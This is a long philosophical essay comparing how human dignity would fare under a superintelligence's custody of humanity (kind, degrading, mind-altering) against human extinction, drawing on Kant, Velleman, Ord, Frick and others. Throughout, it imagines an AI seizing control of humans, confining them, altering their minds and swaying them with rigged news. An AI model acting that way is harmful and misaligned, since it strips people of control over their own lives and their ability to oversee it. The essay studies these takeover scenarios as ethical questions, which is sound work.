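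Even if the effect is real, a few minutes in the visitor's chair is a poor model of a lifetime in custody. It could understate the harm, since the participants knew they would soon go home. It could also overstate the harm, because each powerless participant was sitting opposite or thinking about a more powerful human, whereas under a superintelligence every human would be powerless.

### How a superintelligence differs from human masters

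Human masters needed their slaves for labour, and Patterson thought many of them needed the honour even more, since having someone beneath them made them feel greater. Covey needed his reputation as a famous slave-breaker. Douglass explained in his earlier *Narrative* (1845) that Covey never reported him because that would have meant admitting that a boy of about sixteen had beaten him.

Hegel thought that the master's need for recognition trapped him, because recognition from someone he despises is worth nothing to him. Patterson replied that most masters got all the recognition they wanted from other free people. A superintelligence might need neither labour nor admiration. It would then lack one of the main human motives for degrading people, which is a good reason to think that degrading custody is less likely than the history of slavery suggests. But people would also have nothing to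 withhold from it, so they could not put pressure on it by going on strike.

Human masters also depended on other people to enforce their power. Covey lost his advantage when Bill and Caroline refused to help him, and even the camps used prisoners like Juszek as foremen. A superintelligence with its own machines would not need human guards, so nobody could weaken it by refusing to serve.

Human masters were also eventually defeated. British troops freed Améry from Bergen-Belsen in April 1945, and Douglass escaped from slavery in 1838. Nearly all the testimony about dignity under total power comes from people who outlived that power and wrote for readers beyond its reach. They may have been unusually good at keeping their dignity, or unusually lucky. Levi warned that survivors like him were not the true witnesses, because those who had reached the bottom had not come back to tell of it. People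 in a superintelligence's custody would have no liberating army and no readers outside, so they would have to keep their dignity without the hope that helped some prisoners keep theirs.

These differences make custody look worse than slavery, but the camps and plantations were far crueller than kind custody would be. Most of the testimony is therefore evidence about degrading custody. The Mende slaves are a better guide to kind custody, but hardly anyone recorded what they thought.

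### Resistance when force is useless

If dignity requires enough force to make an oppressor stop, as Douglass made Covey stop, then nobody in custody would have dignity, however well the AI treated them. But Douglass's reason for his claim doesn't support so harsh a conclusion. He said that people can't honour the helpless. Everyone in custody would be equally helpless against the AI, but they would still see one another face illness, grief and human bullies. They would honour a woman who pulled a stranger out of a river as much as people do now.

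On the milder reading, a person needs only to resist at some risk, as Caroline did. This would be possible in degrading custody, and Améry's punch shows that resistance can be worth something to the person who resists even if it fails. But in kind custody, an AI could make such resistance almost impossible by being gentle. Suppose a man attacks one of its machines with an axe every morning, and each time the machine catches the axe, checks that he isn't hurt and hands the axe back. After a month his neighbours will probably find him funny, and he will have risked nothing by attacking the machine.

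The AI might even let him win if it judged that a victory would make him happier. It could retreat from his field and leave him alone for the rest of his life. He would feel as Douglass did after fighting Covey, but Covey really was frightened, while the AI would only be humouring its opponent. He would have regained his felt dignity through a false belief, and if he discovered the truth, he would have good reason to feel more humiliated than before.

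Steinlauf's kind of resistance would survive all of this, because a person can refuse consent without frightening anyone or taking a risk. A man could obey every order the AI gave and still believe it had no right to give them. The AI could end this resistance only by altering his mind with surgery or drugs, or perhaps just with hunger, which ended it in the men Levi described.

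## The argument that extinction is better than survival without dignity

Some people would rather die than live without dignity, and during the Cold War some extended that preference to everybody, under the slogan "better dead than red". If custody under a superintelligence takes away people's dignity, and a life without dignity is worse than death, extinction might seem the kinder outcome. But the argument works only if "dignity" means the same thing in both premises. It must also show that a person may make this choice for the whole species, not only for herself.

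Even for one person, dignity doesn't clearly favour death. Schulman, in *Bioethics and the Question of Human Dignity*, describes an elderly patient with early Alzheimer's disease who might stop taking his heart medicine to die before the dementia gets bad. Some would say he was choosing a more dignified end, and some that hastening his death is incompatible with the equal dignity of all human life. Others would say respecting his dignity means leaving the decision to him.

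### Kant on living honourably

Kant told his students that suicide is never permissible. In the same lectures, which the Ethics of Suicide Digital Archive's *Immanuel Kant* reprints in part, he also said that nobody has to live, but that everyone has to live honourably for as long as they do, which sounds like permission to die rather than live in disgrace.

He could hold both views because he objected to suicide on the ground that someone who kills himself to escape misery treats his own person as a thing he may dispose of. A man who dies because he refuses to do something disgraceful isn't aiming at death, and would gladly go on living if he could do so honourably. The objection didn't rest on life being precious. If it did, he said, we could each have our own opinion of how precious life is, and suicide would often be prudent.

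Most of Kant's examples fit this distinction. He held that a soldier who dies defending his comrades is not a suicide, and that one who runs away is a coward. The hardest case was Cato, the Roman statesman who killed himself to avoid capture by Julius Caesar. Cato championed Roman freedom and feared that if he submitted, everyone else would too. Kant admitted that suicide appeared justified here and called the case the only one of its kind. He still thought the noble course would have been to endure whatever torments Caesar inflicted.

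Someone about to come under a superintelligence's rule would be in much the same position as Cato, who killed himself rather than submit to Caesar. Kant understood the appeal of the idea that a person who can end their life at any moment need not submit to anyone, and can tell "the rudest truths to the cruellest of tyrants". But he thought it contradictory to use freedom to destroy freedom. He would presumably have wanted people in the AI's custody to stay alive and keep speaking bluntly to it.

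However, Kant remarked in the lectures that a man should sacrifice his life rather than dishonour the humanity in his own person "or allow it to be dishonoured". Kerstein's *Dignity, Dementia and Death* discusses a related example in which an honourable man, unjustly accused of treason, must choose between execution and life as a galley slave. Kant thought he should choose execution. If slavery is dishonour enough to require this, people facing degrading custody might seem to have a duty to die.

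The philosopher Dennis Cooley takes the example to mean that the man would throw away his moral agency, and with it his dignity, by choosing the galleys. Kerstein replies that this reading has repugnant consequences. A slave who stayed alive in the hope of freedom, when she could have died in rebellion, would have made herself a mere thing, and her master could then use her however he liked without wronging her. The same would be true of parents who surrendered to a superintelligence to save their children. Kerstein thinks Kant was speaking figuratively when he wrote that people throw away their dignity, since Kant said the same of anyone who tells a lie.

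Kant's better-supported view is that people should die rather than do certain things. If the AI ordered a man to denounce his neighbour or die, Kant would tell him to refuse. But kind custody doesn't require anyone to do anything disgraceful, and people in degrading custody would mostly suffer disgraceful acts rather than commit them. Kant would also let people risk their lives fighting the AI, so long as they weren't trying to get killed.

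### Velleman on what respect can require

Velleman (1999), in *A Right of Self-Termination?*, keeps Kant's objection to most suicides but makes an exception for some people who are losing their dignity. He became interested in the question while he was having chemotherapy. At a dinner, another philosopher defended smoking on the ground that its pleasures were worth an early death, and Velleman felt insulted. He later concluded that this was because the smoker was treating his own death as a loss that enough pleasure could make up for, which implied that Velleman's death would be no more than that either.

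Velleman distinguishes between what is good for a person and the value in a person. He argues that what is good for someone matters only because she matters, just as a spare part is worth keeping only if the machine is. He concludes that weighing her comfort against her own value makes no sense, and that she may not end her life merely because she is no longer getting enough out of it.

But respecting someone's value does not always mean keeping her alive. People bury corpses and burn tattered flags out of respect for what they were. Velleman thinks respect can likewise justify a person's death if her dignity is deteriorating and she can't get it back. He takes an example from the philosopher Frances Kamm, in which a patient's pain is so bad that her whole life is focused on it. Velleman thinks death is justified here because the pain has left her unable to choose any goal except relief,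 not because of how much it hurts.

Most custody falls outside this exception. Dignity in Velleman's sense depends on being able to think about what to do and act on one's reasons, not on social status, keeping up appearances or how much respect a person gets. An AI could put a woman in a cage with a label on it and she would still have all of this dignity. The exception would cover her only if the AI altered her mind or tortured her until she could no longer reason.

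McMahan (2017), in *Human Dignity, Suicide, and Assisting Others to Die*, shows what can go wrong when people ignore such restrictions. Nussbaum holds that a life without certain capabilities is incompatible with human dignity. Velleman holds that we may sometimes destroy something that has dignity if it would otherwise deteriorate in a way that offends against that dignity. Together, these claims seem to allow killing people with severe cognitive disabilities, which neither philosopher would accept. McMahan traces the problem to their different understandings of dignity, since Nussbaum means a dignified condition and Velleman means inner worth.

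The argument for extinction can easily make the same mistake. It starts from the claim that people in custody can't live with dignity, which may well be true of their condition, but then assumes they have lost the worth that makes it wrong to kill them. On the inner-worth account that assumption is false, because people keep all of that worth whether their custody is kind, indifferent or degrading.

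McMahan thinks dignity doesn't forbid suicide. He argues that someone who kills herself to avoid terrible suffering does so for her own sake, so she isn't treating herself as a mere means. He also points out that if our rational nature always took priority over happiness, it would be wrong to drive to the shop for ice cream, because the trip slightly increases the risk of death. These are good objections to Kant and Velleman. If they succeed, a captive in degrading custody could be justified in ending her life because her suffering was unbearable, even if she hadn't lost her dignity. But McMahan's defence of helping someone to die assumes that death is good for that person and that she wants it, so it doesn't support killing captives who want to live.

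### What dying patients mean by lost dignity

Patients who would rather die than lose their dignity are seldom talking about their inner worth. In Oregon, where doctors may prescribe lethal medication to some terminally ill patients, those who ask for it often mention loss of dignity, and even more often loss of autonomy. They presumably mean control over their own lives, not autonomy in Kant's sense, the capacity to recognise the moral law.

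Citing the psychiatrist Harvey Chochinov's 2002 study of dignity in 213 terminally ill patients, Kerstein describes a common usage in bioethics in which a patient loses dignity if he comes to think less of himself, perhaps because he can no longer feed himself. This is felt dignity, and a patient who has lost it is worth as much as before.

Losing felt dignity can still be a serious reason for wanting to die, but these patients are a poor guide to what people would want in custody. Oregon requires a doctor to certify that the patient has six months or less to live. Such patients give up a few months at the end of an illness, while a healthy woman of twenty in kind custody would give up perhaps sixty years. The patients who ask for the medication are also the ones who found their condition hardest to accept. Others just as ill and dependent decide to carry on, and some people in custody would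 surely do the same.

### Jaspers on the bomb and total rule

The German philosopher Karl Jaspers came close to applying the argument to all of humanity. In *The Future of Mankind* (1958), he wrote that only totalitarian rule was as great a danger as the atomic bomb, which threatened human existence. Totalitarian rule destroys all freedom and human dignity through terror, so he thought it threatened to leave people without a life worth living. Bousquet (2024), in *Nuclear existentialism*, explains that Jaspers therefore refused to accept surrendering to totalitarianism to avoid nuclear war. Jaspers thought that a life worth living could justify risking and sacrificing everyone's lives, not just one person's.

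Staking a life is very different from sacrificing it, because someone who stakes a life hopes to keep it. Jaspers wanted humanity to escape both dangers and did not recommend that it die. He thought escaping them required a moral change in individuals, which an "enlightened fear" of the bomb could help bring about. According to Andren, he also wanted states to cooperate under treaties and shared institutions that limited their sovereignty. In television lectures in the 1960s, Jaspers said that complete ruin is possible with freedom but certain without it. If he was right, a country that risks nuclear war to stay free does so to avoid certain ruin.

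But Jaspers had lived under total rule. He stayed in Germany throughout the Nazi period, and he and his wife escaped deportation to a concentration camp by a few weeks. After the war he wrote that thousands of Germans had sought or found death in resisting the regime, while survivors like him had preferred to stay alive, for the weak but correct reason that their deaths would not have helped. He felt guilty about surviving. Still, if life under total rule was no better than death, it is hard to see why he was right to stay alive. He could reply that he was waiting for the regime to fall, whereas people ruled by a superintelligence might have no reason to expect its rule to end.

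Hans Morgenthau, a leading theorist of international relations, admired Jaspers's book but saw a problem with sacrificing all life. As Bousquet recounts, Morgenthau thought that people can give meaning to their deaths by dying for a cause, and can hope that others will remember them. A nuclear war would kill the people who might have benefited from the sacrifice or remembered it. Cato thought that his death might spur the Romans to fight on for their freedom, which it could not have done if they had all died with him.

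Others doubted that the two dangers were comparable. In *Atomic Warfare and the End of Humanity*, Agamben (2023) discusses the French writer Maurice Blanchot's criticism of Jaspers, and finds it peculiar that Jaspers treated Bolshevik rule as a danger as deadly as the bomb. The Soviet Union's collapse in 1991 supports their doubts. Hundreds of millions of people who had lived under communist governments were alive to see it, and a nuclear war to save them from those governments would have killed a great many of them. The collapse doesn't refute Jaspers's view of a tyranny that could never end, but it is a reason to be wary of anyone who is sure they are facing one.

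### From one death to everyone's

In *Has Man a Future?*, Russell (1961) titled one of his chapters on the nuclear age "Liberty or Death?" The words recall Patrick Henry, the American revolutionary who reportedly said in 1775, "Give me liberty, or give me death!" Henry was speaking about his own life. His neighbours would have considered him a greater danger than the British if he had proposed killing everyone in Virginia in the event of a British victory.

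Extinction would kill people who wanted to live. Many would find kind custody bearable, and some already say they would prefer it to everyone's death. Others would hate it but stay alive for their children or out of curiosity. Some would probably want to keep living even in degrading custody, as most prisoners in the camps did. They need not be mistaken about their dignity, since a person can know exactly how badly she is being treated and still want to live to see her sister again.

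A vote would not solve this problem. Jean-Paul Sartre wrote in October 1945 that a humanity with atomic bombs would have to consent to living "every day, every minute", but humanity has no single will with which to consent. If nine-tenths of adults voted for extinction, the other tenth would still die against their will. Even a unanimous vote would leave out young children, who can't yet understand the question but have the most years to lose.

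Killing everyone to protect their dignity would itself violate it. Velleman's comparison with flags fails because a flag has no wishes about what happens to it. Suppose a group of scientists released a lethal virus on the eve of an AI takeover, to spare people from living under a power that could override any of their decisions. The scientists would have overridden every decision anyone was going to make. Even if they acted out of pity, they would have given billions of people no say in whether they lived, which denies people's authority over their own lives more completely than kind custody would.

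The argument also fails if dignity is equal standing, although people in custody could lose much of that. Stateless refugees have lost much of their standing, and nobody thinks killing them would therefore be better. The Nazis took away Jews' standing before they murdered them. If we treated people's loss of standing as a reason for their death, we would be accepting the verdict that Améry thought they should appeal against. Someone who has lost her standing needs other people to restore it, and they can't do that if she is dead.

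Someone who prefers extinction might answer that it needn't involve killing. The philosopher David Benatar distinguishes extinction by killing from extinction in which people stop having children and the last generation dies naturally. Velleman's account of dignity allows the second kind, since he thinks the value of persons obliges us to respect the people who exist, not to create more. A couple in degrading custody would wrong nobody by deciding not to have a child who would grow up in a cage.

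This form of the argument is much more defensible, but it depends on what the child's life would be like. The couple would be sparing a child from squalor and fear, not from a life without inner worth. If humans were kept kindly and children could grow up healthy and safe, many couples would want children, and humanity would die out only if something stopped those couples from having them. An AI that wanted to keep humans could also breed them regardless of what the parents decided.

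It may also be reasonable to risk extinction to avoid custody, even if it would be wrong to choose extinction. Kant's soldier risks his life without trying to lose it, and rebels against a superintelligence might risk everyone's lives in the same way. But the soldier risks mainly his own life, while the rebels would be risking the lives of people who had never agreed to it. They might be able to justify the rebellion to those people if it had one chance in a thousand of killing everyone, but it is hard to see how they could if it had one chance in two, at least when the custody was kind.

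### What remains of the argument for mind-altering custody

In mind-altering custody, people might really lose the dignity that rests on reason. Bostrom notes that the Stoics believed people ought to kill themselves if they know their rational agency is at risk. In the *Metaphysics of Morals*, Kant described a similar case, in which a man bitten by a mad dog felt the first signs of rabies and killed himself so that he would not harm anyone in his madness. Kant asked whether the man had done wrong and left readers to decide. Someone who expected the AI to turn her into a docile guard for other prisoners could have the same motive.

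Cooley goes further than Kant and claims that people who know they will become severely demented have a duty to die before that happens. Kerstein disagrees. He argues that losing one's reason is sad but is not in itself an insult to the person one used to be. A former Olympic sprinter who can no longer run at sixty-five has suffered no indignity, though making him put on spikes and limp round a track would be one. Similarly, people whose minds the AI had destroyed would not insult their former selves just by being alive, but the AI could insult those former selves by putting these people on display.

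Kerstein doesn't think even the prospect of such an insult justifies suicide. He imagines Julia, who has early Alzheimer's disease and one to three years left before she loses her reason. After that, the only relative who can take charge of her care will mock her. Kerstein argues that if she killed herself now to avoid the mockery, she would give up years of life as a person to prevent something that can't reduce the worth she has during those years. By this reasoning, people who expect the AI to alter their minds in two years should live those two years. The reasoning is much weaker if the surgery is tomorrow morning, because they would give up only one night.

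Kerstein considers a patient who, while still competent, asks his doctor to end his life once he has advanced Alzheimer's, and the doctor promises to do it. Kant seems to have thought that only persons have dignity and everything else is a mere thing. If that is right, breaking the promise would disrespect the person the patient used to be, even if he now enjoyed watching television and sitting outdoors. Kerstein recognises that many people will doubt this because they think a contented life has value in itself, whether or not the one living it can reason.

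People who expected the AI to take them into custody and alter their minds could leave similar instructions, perhaps with rebels it had not yet caught. The instructions might give the rebels a reason to kill the signers, at least if the mental damage was permanent and dignity depends on the ability to reason. If Lee and George are right, many of the signers would still have all their inner worth, and killing them would be as wrong as killing anyone else.

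Nobody could consent to death on behalf of the next generation. Children whom the AI bred without the capacity to reason would have no earlier selves who could have left instructions or been insulted. If the children were in constant pain, the rebels might have a reason to end their lives, as a vet might with a suffering animal. But if they were healthy and content, killing them would take away the only life they had without restoring anyone's dignity.

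## How each account ranks custody against extinction

A superintelligence that killed everyone would leave nobody whose dignity it could violate, while one that kept people in cages would go on violating their dignity every day. Someone who judged outcomes only by how many people the AI wronged would therefore prefer extinction if custody lasted long enough. Killing everyone alive would wrong about eight billion people. If people in degrading custody had a hundred million children a year, the AI would wrong more than a hundred billion people within a thousand years.

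Counting violations is a bad way to rank custody against extinction, because by the same reasoning a hospital could end medical negligence by killing all its patients. An empty world contains no violations only because it contains nobody to respect. To compare it with custody, we need to know whether the absence of people is good, bad or neither.

Torres (2025), in *Four Key Concepts in Existential Health Care Ethics*, distinguishes going extinct from being extinct, as one might distinguish dying from being dead. Philosophers fall into three groups based on how they judge each. On equivalence views, extinction is bad only to the extent that people suffer or die early in the process. On further-loss views, being extinct is also bad because the world would lack future lives, science, friendships and jokes. Pro-extinctionists think being extinct would be better than continuing to exist, though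 nearly all of them condemn killing people to bring it about.

An equivalence theorist would choose kind custody over a massacre, since nobody would have to die early. A further-loss theorist would usually agree and add that people in custody could still write songs. A pro-extinctionist would condemn the massacre too, but might see custody as one more reason for couples not to have children.

Extinction can also violate people's dignity without hurting anyone. Suppose the AI talks everyone out of having children, and the last human dies of old age 120 years later. On an equivalence view, nothing about this is bad if the AI's arguments were good and people accepted them freely. But Pettit understands respect as a robust commitment to giving people reasons, rather than producing beliefs in them by whatever means work. If the AI swayed people with rigged news and loneliness timed to make them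 give in, it would violate the dignity of everyone it steered, even if they all lived long and pleasant lives.

### Promoting dignity and respecting it

People can respond to something valuable by promoting it, which means trying to bring about more of it, or by respecting it, which means treating whatever there is of it properly. For example, someone who respects promises keeps the ones they have made, but doesn't make extra ones in order to keep more promises.

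People who believe in inner worth presumably think that we should respect it, rather than promote it by increasing the total amount. If dignity were something to promote, a world with more beings who had it would be better. A person in a cage has as much inner worth as anyone else, so an AI that bred eighty billion people in cages would multiply the inner worth on Earth by about ten. Nobody who believes in inner worth would think this made the world better.

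Kantians usually say so explicitly. Dean, in *The Peculiar Idea of Respect for a Capacity*, quotes Allen Wood, who rests Kantian ethics on the absolute worth of rational nature and derives our duties from the conduct that shows respect for it. Stith (2004), in *The Priority of Respect*, warns that even the word "value" can mislead when we apply it to persons. We replace valuable things with equally good ones, so the word can seem to justify destroying and replacing people.

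Owen Clifton makes a related point in an article abstract published by Queen's University. Clifton objects to the idea that we should postpone extinction so that rational activity continues, arguing that we have reason to make people rational but not to create people who will be rational. For example, parents owe it to their daughter to teach her to think, even though they had no duty to her to conceive her.

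Respect therefore does not directly rank custody and extinction. It forbids the AI to kill people or cage them, but we can't infer from this which would be worse, just as we can't infer from the fact that the law forbids both theft and perjury which is the more serious crime.

T. M. Scanlon's contractualist theory provides an indirect ranking, at least for people who are already alive. On this theory, an act is wrong if it breaks a principle that nobody could reasonably reject. Each living person could object to a principle that let the AI kill them and to one that let it rule them. Most would surely object more strongly to the first, at least if the rule was kind. This comparison favours kind custody over extinction without adding up people's dignity.

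But people who never exist can't object to anything, so contractualism gives no reason to keep the species going for their sake once the present generation has died. A reason to do that would have to come from elsewhere, perhaps from the value of humanity as a whole.

### Whether having no equivalent rules out comparison

Kant claims that whatever has dignity has no equivalent. This might mean only that nothing can replace it, or it might mean that we can't compare losses of such things at all.

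The second reading is hard to accept. Losing two Vermeers in a fire is worse than losing one, even though neither painting could have replaced the other. A lifeboat crew that can reach either five swimmers or one will normally go to the five, without having to think that the one is worth a fifth as much as the five together. The philosopher John Taurek argued in 1977 that numbers shouldn't count in such cases, but few people have followed him. So Kant's claim seems to rule out exchange but allow comparison.

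Ruling out exchange is enough to reject some arguments for extinction. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares quote the AI researcher Richard Sutton in *Why don't you care about the values of any entities*, on the website of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Sutton asks whether it would be so bad if AIs killed us all and humans were not the final form of intelligent life. Finneron-Burns discusses a similar argument in *‘Humanity’*, Derek Shiller's claim that we should engineer our own extinction to free resources for artificial minds, assuming their lives would be much better than ours. A Kantian could agree that the new minds would have dignity and even be happier than us, and still deny that creating them could make up for killing anyone.

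Some definitions of humanity make this kind of replacement harder to see. Bostrom defines humanity as intelligent life that originated on Earth, and Ord would also count any new kinds of moral agents we gave rise to. On either definition, humanity could survive even if every human being died.

Kant's claim also counts against the AI in kind custody. The AI could not say that four centuries of excellent health made up for taking control of people's future. A man can accept the AI's medicine and still object to its reading his letters.

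In the first three kinds of custody, everyone still has their inner worth, so someone who prefers custody to extinction isn't giving up dignity to survive. They are choosing an AI that wrongs people by ruling them over one that wrongs people by killing them, and nothing can replace the people killed.

### The four accounts and the four kinds of custody

The table below assumes the AI can answer for its reasons. If it can't, the losses remain but the violations disappear, except any its builders committed. "Both" means that people lose dignity in one sense while the AI violates a claim they still have, or that the AI violates their dignity while destroying it. The last column compares custody with an extinction in which the AI kills everyone.

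| Account | Kind custody | Indifferent custody | Degrading custody | Mind-altering custody | Compared with extinction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inner worth | Violation (disputed) | Violation | Violation | Both, or violation alone (disputed) | Custody is better, except perhaps when it alters minds |
| Standing | Both | Neither or both (disputed) | Both | Both (disputed) | Custody is better if people might regain their standing |
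| Capabilities | Both (disputed) | Both (disputed) | Both | Both | Kind custody is better; degrading custody depends on the chance of recovery |
| Stature | Loss | Loss | Loss | Loss | Custody is slightly better (disputed) |

*Inner worth in kind custody.* Whether kind custody violates dignity depends mainly on whether the AI has any right to rule, but Pettit's word "robust" gives another reason to suspect a violation. An AI might explain every decision honestly as long as its explanations worked, but be ready to manipulate people if they stopped working. It would then lack the commitment that Pettit thinks respect requires, even while it told the truth, and people might never find out.

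If dignity rests on agency that people can use now, people in custody whose minds the AI had completely altered would have no inner worth, so dignity would give us no reason to prefer either custody or extinction. To choose between them, we would have to ask whether these people were content or in pain. If dignity rests on a rational nature, most of them would still have dignity, and killing them would violate it further.

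Fasoro, in *‘True dignity’ and ‘respect-worthiness’*, finds two kinds of dignity in Kant, one that people have because they are capable of morality and another that they have only if they fulfil their duties. A prisoner in a cage could have both, since she could still share her food or keep a secret. People who could no longer recognise a duty would have lost the second kind, whether or not they kept the first.

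The cell for standing in indifferent custody has two answers because farmers whom the AI ignored could keep nearly all their standing, while people it stored separately would have none.

*Standing in mind-altering custody.* Margalit (2007), in *Human Dignity between Kitsch and Deification*, compares respect for humans to the respect aristocrats receive for their family tree rather than for what they do. The family here is humanity. A duke's eldest son is still the heir if he never learns to speak, and people whose minds the AI had altered might likewise still belong to the family. But someone has to remember the family tree, so this argument fails if the AI has altered everyone, as Killmister's honorary membership does.

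On the capabilities account, people in custody fall short of a fully dignified condition whether the AI is kind or indifferent. Whether the AI also violates their dignity depends on whether it owes them what they lack. That is easier to show if the AI governs them than if it has merely failed to notice them.

On Nussbaum's account, people in kind custody are better off than the dead. She doesn't let a surplus of one capability make up for a shortage of another, but this doesn't make all lives below her threshold equally bad. The threshold marks what justice requires, and we can still compare lives that fall below it. Someone who has nine of the ten capabilities has more of what dignity calls for than a dead person, who has none.

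Degrading custody is much harder to rank against extinction, because people would have so few capabilities. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy observes that some people find life not worth living without self-respect. Others in the same position want to live, so the AI could not settle the question for all of them by killing them.

*Stature compared with extinction.* If a superintelligence kills us, it has already surpassed us, so extinction preserves none of our stature. Custody might at least leave some people who could look after a wood or wonder at the stars, which is part of what Kateb admires. It would lose that advantage if it altered minds so much that nobody was capable of language. Someone who cares about the greatness of the species might still prefer that humanity had died out before anything surpassed it, as a boxer might retire to stay undefeated.

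### Humanity as something worth keeping

The accounts in the table mostly concern what the AI does to individuals, but some philosophers think we also have reason to preserve humanity itself. Mogensen points out in *Philosophical Considerations Relevant to Valuing Continued Human Survival* that billions of people will die even if humanity doesn't go extinct, many of them horribly and too early. The key difference from extinction seems to be that others will survive them.

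In *On the survival of humanity*, Frick (2017) contrasts two explanations of why humanity's survival should matter. One is that we have reason to maximise the number of happy lives. The other is that humanity has final value, or value for its own sake, and that sustaining it is the right response to this value.

Like respect, the second explanation doesn't imply that more people would always be better. Finneron-Burns quotes Frick's remark that we can cherish or protect something without wanting more instances of it. The remark is true of the Great Sphinx of Giza. But she objects that if it applies to individual humans, we could respect all of them and still let humanity end, since humans die and the Sphinx doesn't. She thinks humanity is more like a forest. People who value a forest must replace its trees but needn't plant other forests. Frick told her that he didn't mean to permit extinction.

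*Against Conditional Beneficence* makes a related complaint about Frick's distinction between "state-regarding" and "bearer-regarding" reasons, arguing that he conflates whether we have reason to create valuable things with whether the value of a state of affairs comes before the value of the things in it. This seems a useful correction. A woman may care about a world with people in it only because she cares about people, and still be glad that there will be more of them.

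Kind custody would preserve humanity but put a superintelligence in charge, so Frick's reason for preserving humanity would still apply, though perhaps with less force. According to Finneron-Burns, Frick thinks humanity's value calls for people to flourish, not just for the species to struggle on. His view therefore gives hardly any support to survival in degrading custody.

Indifferent custody could preserve people but lose much else. Frick imagines separate generations of humans, each starting from scratch and unaware that the previous one existed. He thinks the species would survive but much of what we mean by "humanity" would not. An AI that wanted a reserve of humans might do something like this by letting one generation die and raising the next from frozen embryos. The children would still have full inner worth, but they would have no contact with earlier generations.

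Finneron-Burns goes further and argues that humanity consists of human bodies together with reason, culture and flourishing. In a case she calls the Stupid Virus, a virus removes everyone's ability to reason. In Hell on Earth, every human lives a wretched life, perhaps because of a repressive world government. She concludes that humanity has ended in both cases, although billions of people may still be alive. By her definition, mind-altering and degrading custody would also end humanity, but humanity could continue under kind custody.

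Her definition captures something a head count misses. Few people who worry about human extinction would be reassured to hear that a herd of contented, speechless humans would survive. But the definition has odd results if custody ends. Suppose the AI puts everyone in cages in 2050 and opens them in 2090. By this definition, a woman who was twenty when the cages closed would have lived through humanity's extinction and, at sixty, its return. It seems more natural to say that humanity had survived something terrible.

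Saying that humanity has ended while people are still in cages also risks implying that those people may be killed. Finneron-Burns suggests that if flourishing gives humanity its value, we might prefer human extinction in Hell on Earth, since that value has already gone. But the woman in the cage hasn't lost what makes it wrong to kill her. Finneron-Burns herself says that the good of humanity and the good of individual humans can conflict, so even if humanity had ended, it would not follow that anyone may kill the people who remain.

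### The chance of recovery

Custody means that humans can't remove the AI, but it could end in other ways, whereas extinction would be permanent. The AI might hand power back, break down, or lose a fight with another AI that then left people to govern themselves.

The effect of even a small chance is easy to calculate with invented numbers. Suppose that each year there is a 0.1% chance that custody ends and people regain control of their affairs, whatever happened in earlier years. The chance that custody lasts a whole year is then 0.999, and the chance that it lasts a thousand years is 0.999 multiplied by itself a thousand times, or about 0.37. So the chance that people get out within that time is

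1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63, or 63%.

If the AI's control is permanent, the yearly chance is zero and so is the chance over a thousand years or a million.

The 63% figure depends heavily on the yearly chance of custody ending staying the same, and a superintelligence would probably get better at keeping control. If that chance were 0.1% for the first century and halved at the start of each later one, custody would have only about an 18% chance of ever ending. If the chance stayed at 0.1% but the AI also had a separate 0.1% chance each year of killing everyone, people would have about a 43% chance of leaving custody within a thousand years and the same chance of dying out.

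On these figures, survival is better if dignity is equal standing, because people can get standing back. The Earl of Mar lost his title for leading the Jacobite rising of 1715. Parliament restored it to a descendant in 1824, which would have been impossible if there had been no descendants. Similarly, people who came out of custody could again share in ruling their society, even if nobody then alive had ever done so.

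Capabilities could also be recovered if custody ended. Political control would return first, along with the security that people in custody lack. People might need several generations to learn to use these capabilities well, whereas extinction would make any recovery impossible.

Recovery would do less for any particular person. Someone who lived in custody for eighty years would have only about an 8% chance of seeing it end. On the original figures, there is an even chance that custody would last at least 690 years or so, more than twenty generations. The Earl of Mar, for example, died in exile and did not benefit from an Act of Parliament passed ninety years later.

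The argument also has to fail once the chance of getting out is small enough. If the chance were one in a billion each year, people would have about a one-in-a-million chance of getting out within a thousand years. It would be callous to tell people living in squalor that those odds made their suffering worthwhile. Those who want to live anyway don't need the odds to justify it, and those who don't are unlikely to change their minds over a one-in-a-million chance for their distant descendants.

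On the inner-worth account, the chance of release makes very little difference. People in kind, indifferent or degrading custody have lost no inner worth, so they have none to recover. Killing them would be just as wrong if they had no chance of release as if they had a 63% chance. Release would still matter a great deal because the AI would stop wronging them, but it would not change their worth.

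Mind-altering custody is the exception if inner worth depends on agency that people can use now. If the AI had drugged people, they would regain their dignity once the drugs stopped. If it had used surgery but left their genes alone, they could never regain it, but their children might be born able to reason, and the population would then include people with dignity again.

Stature is also different, because people could regain their freedom without regaining their rank. If the AI moved to the Moon and left people alone, humans would govern the Earth again but still not be the most intelligent beings to have come from it.

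### People born into custody

Within a century or so, almost everyone in custody would have been born there. Strictly speaking, these people would not have lost their standing or their capabilities, since they never had them. Humanity as a whole would have lost something, but a girl born 300 years into custody could complain only that the AI denies her what it owes her. So the longer custody lasts, the more the charge against it is violation rather than loss.

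The AI might reply that a woman born under its rule has nothing to complain about. Her parents met in a town it built, and without its rule they would never have had her. If her life is worth living, custody hasn't made her worse off. Philosophers call this the non-identity problem, which Derek Parfit made famous.

This defence isn't convincing. A slave owner could have said the same to any child whose parents had met on his plantation, and nobody would accept that this entitled him to own the child. He wronged the child by how he treated her once she existed, however she came to exist. On an account based on respect, the girl in custody can likewise reply that she doesn't have to give up her rights in return for being alive.

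If we consider only people not yet born, extinction wrongs nobody, because they would never exist, while custody wrongs billions. This seems to favour a world in which people in custody stop having children, and a strict believer in respect might accept that conclusion.

But the same reasoning applies to life without a superintelligence. In every generation someone robs, enslaves or humiliates someone else. If these wrongs counted against having children and nothing counted in favour, people should have stopped having children long ago. The mistake is to assume that a life should not begin if the person living it will be wronged. The girl may be furious that the AI reads her letters and still be very glad to be alive.

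How glad would depend on whether the custody was kind or degrading. Children in kind custody could have lives that most people in history would have envied, but those in degrading custody might not, and they would have no memory of anything better to sustain them.

### Extinction and permanent dystopia in one category

The philosopher Toby Ord puts extinction and some kinds of custody in the same category, existential catastrophe. He defines this as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, according to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' discussion of *The Precipice*. Extinction would do this, and so would a collapse of civilisation from which people could never recover. Ord (2020) adds a third possibility, an unrecoverable dystopia, in which civilisation is intact but "locked into a terrible form, with little or no value".

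The category makes sense for someone deciding what to prevent. In an interview with the Los Angeles Review of Books, Ord called extinction the most striking form of existential risk because it would cut off everything humans could have achieved over thousands of generations, but he said other outcomes could erase this potential too. One precaution may also prevent several of these outcomes. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that backing off from building superintelligence for the foreseeable future is the best way both to keep living people safe and to give the long-term future a better chance. Anyone who can still take that option does not need to decide whether custody or extinction is worse.

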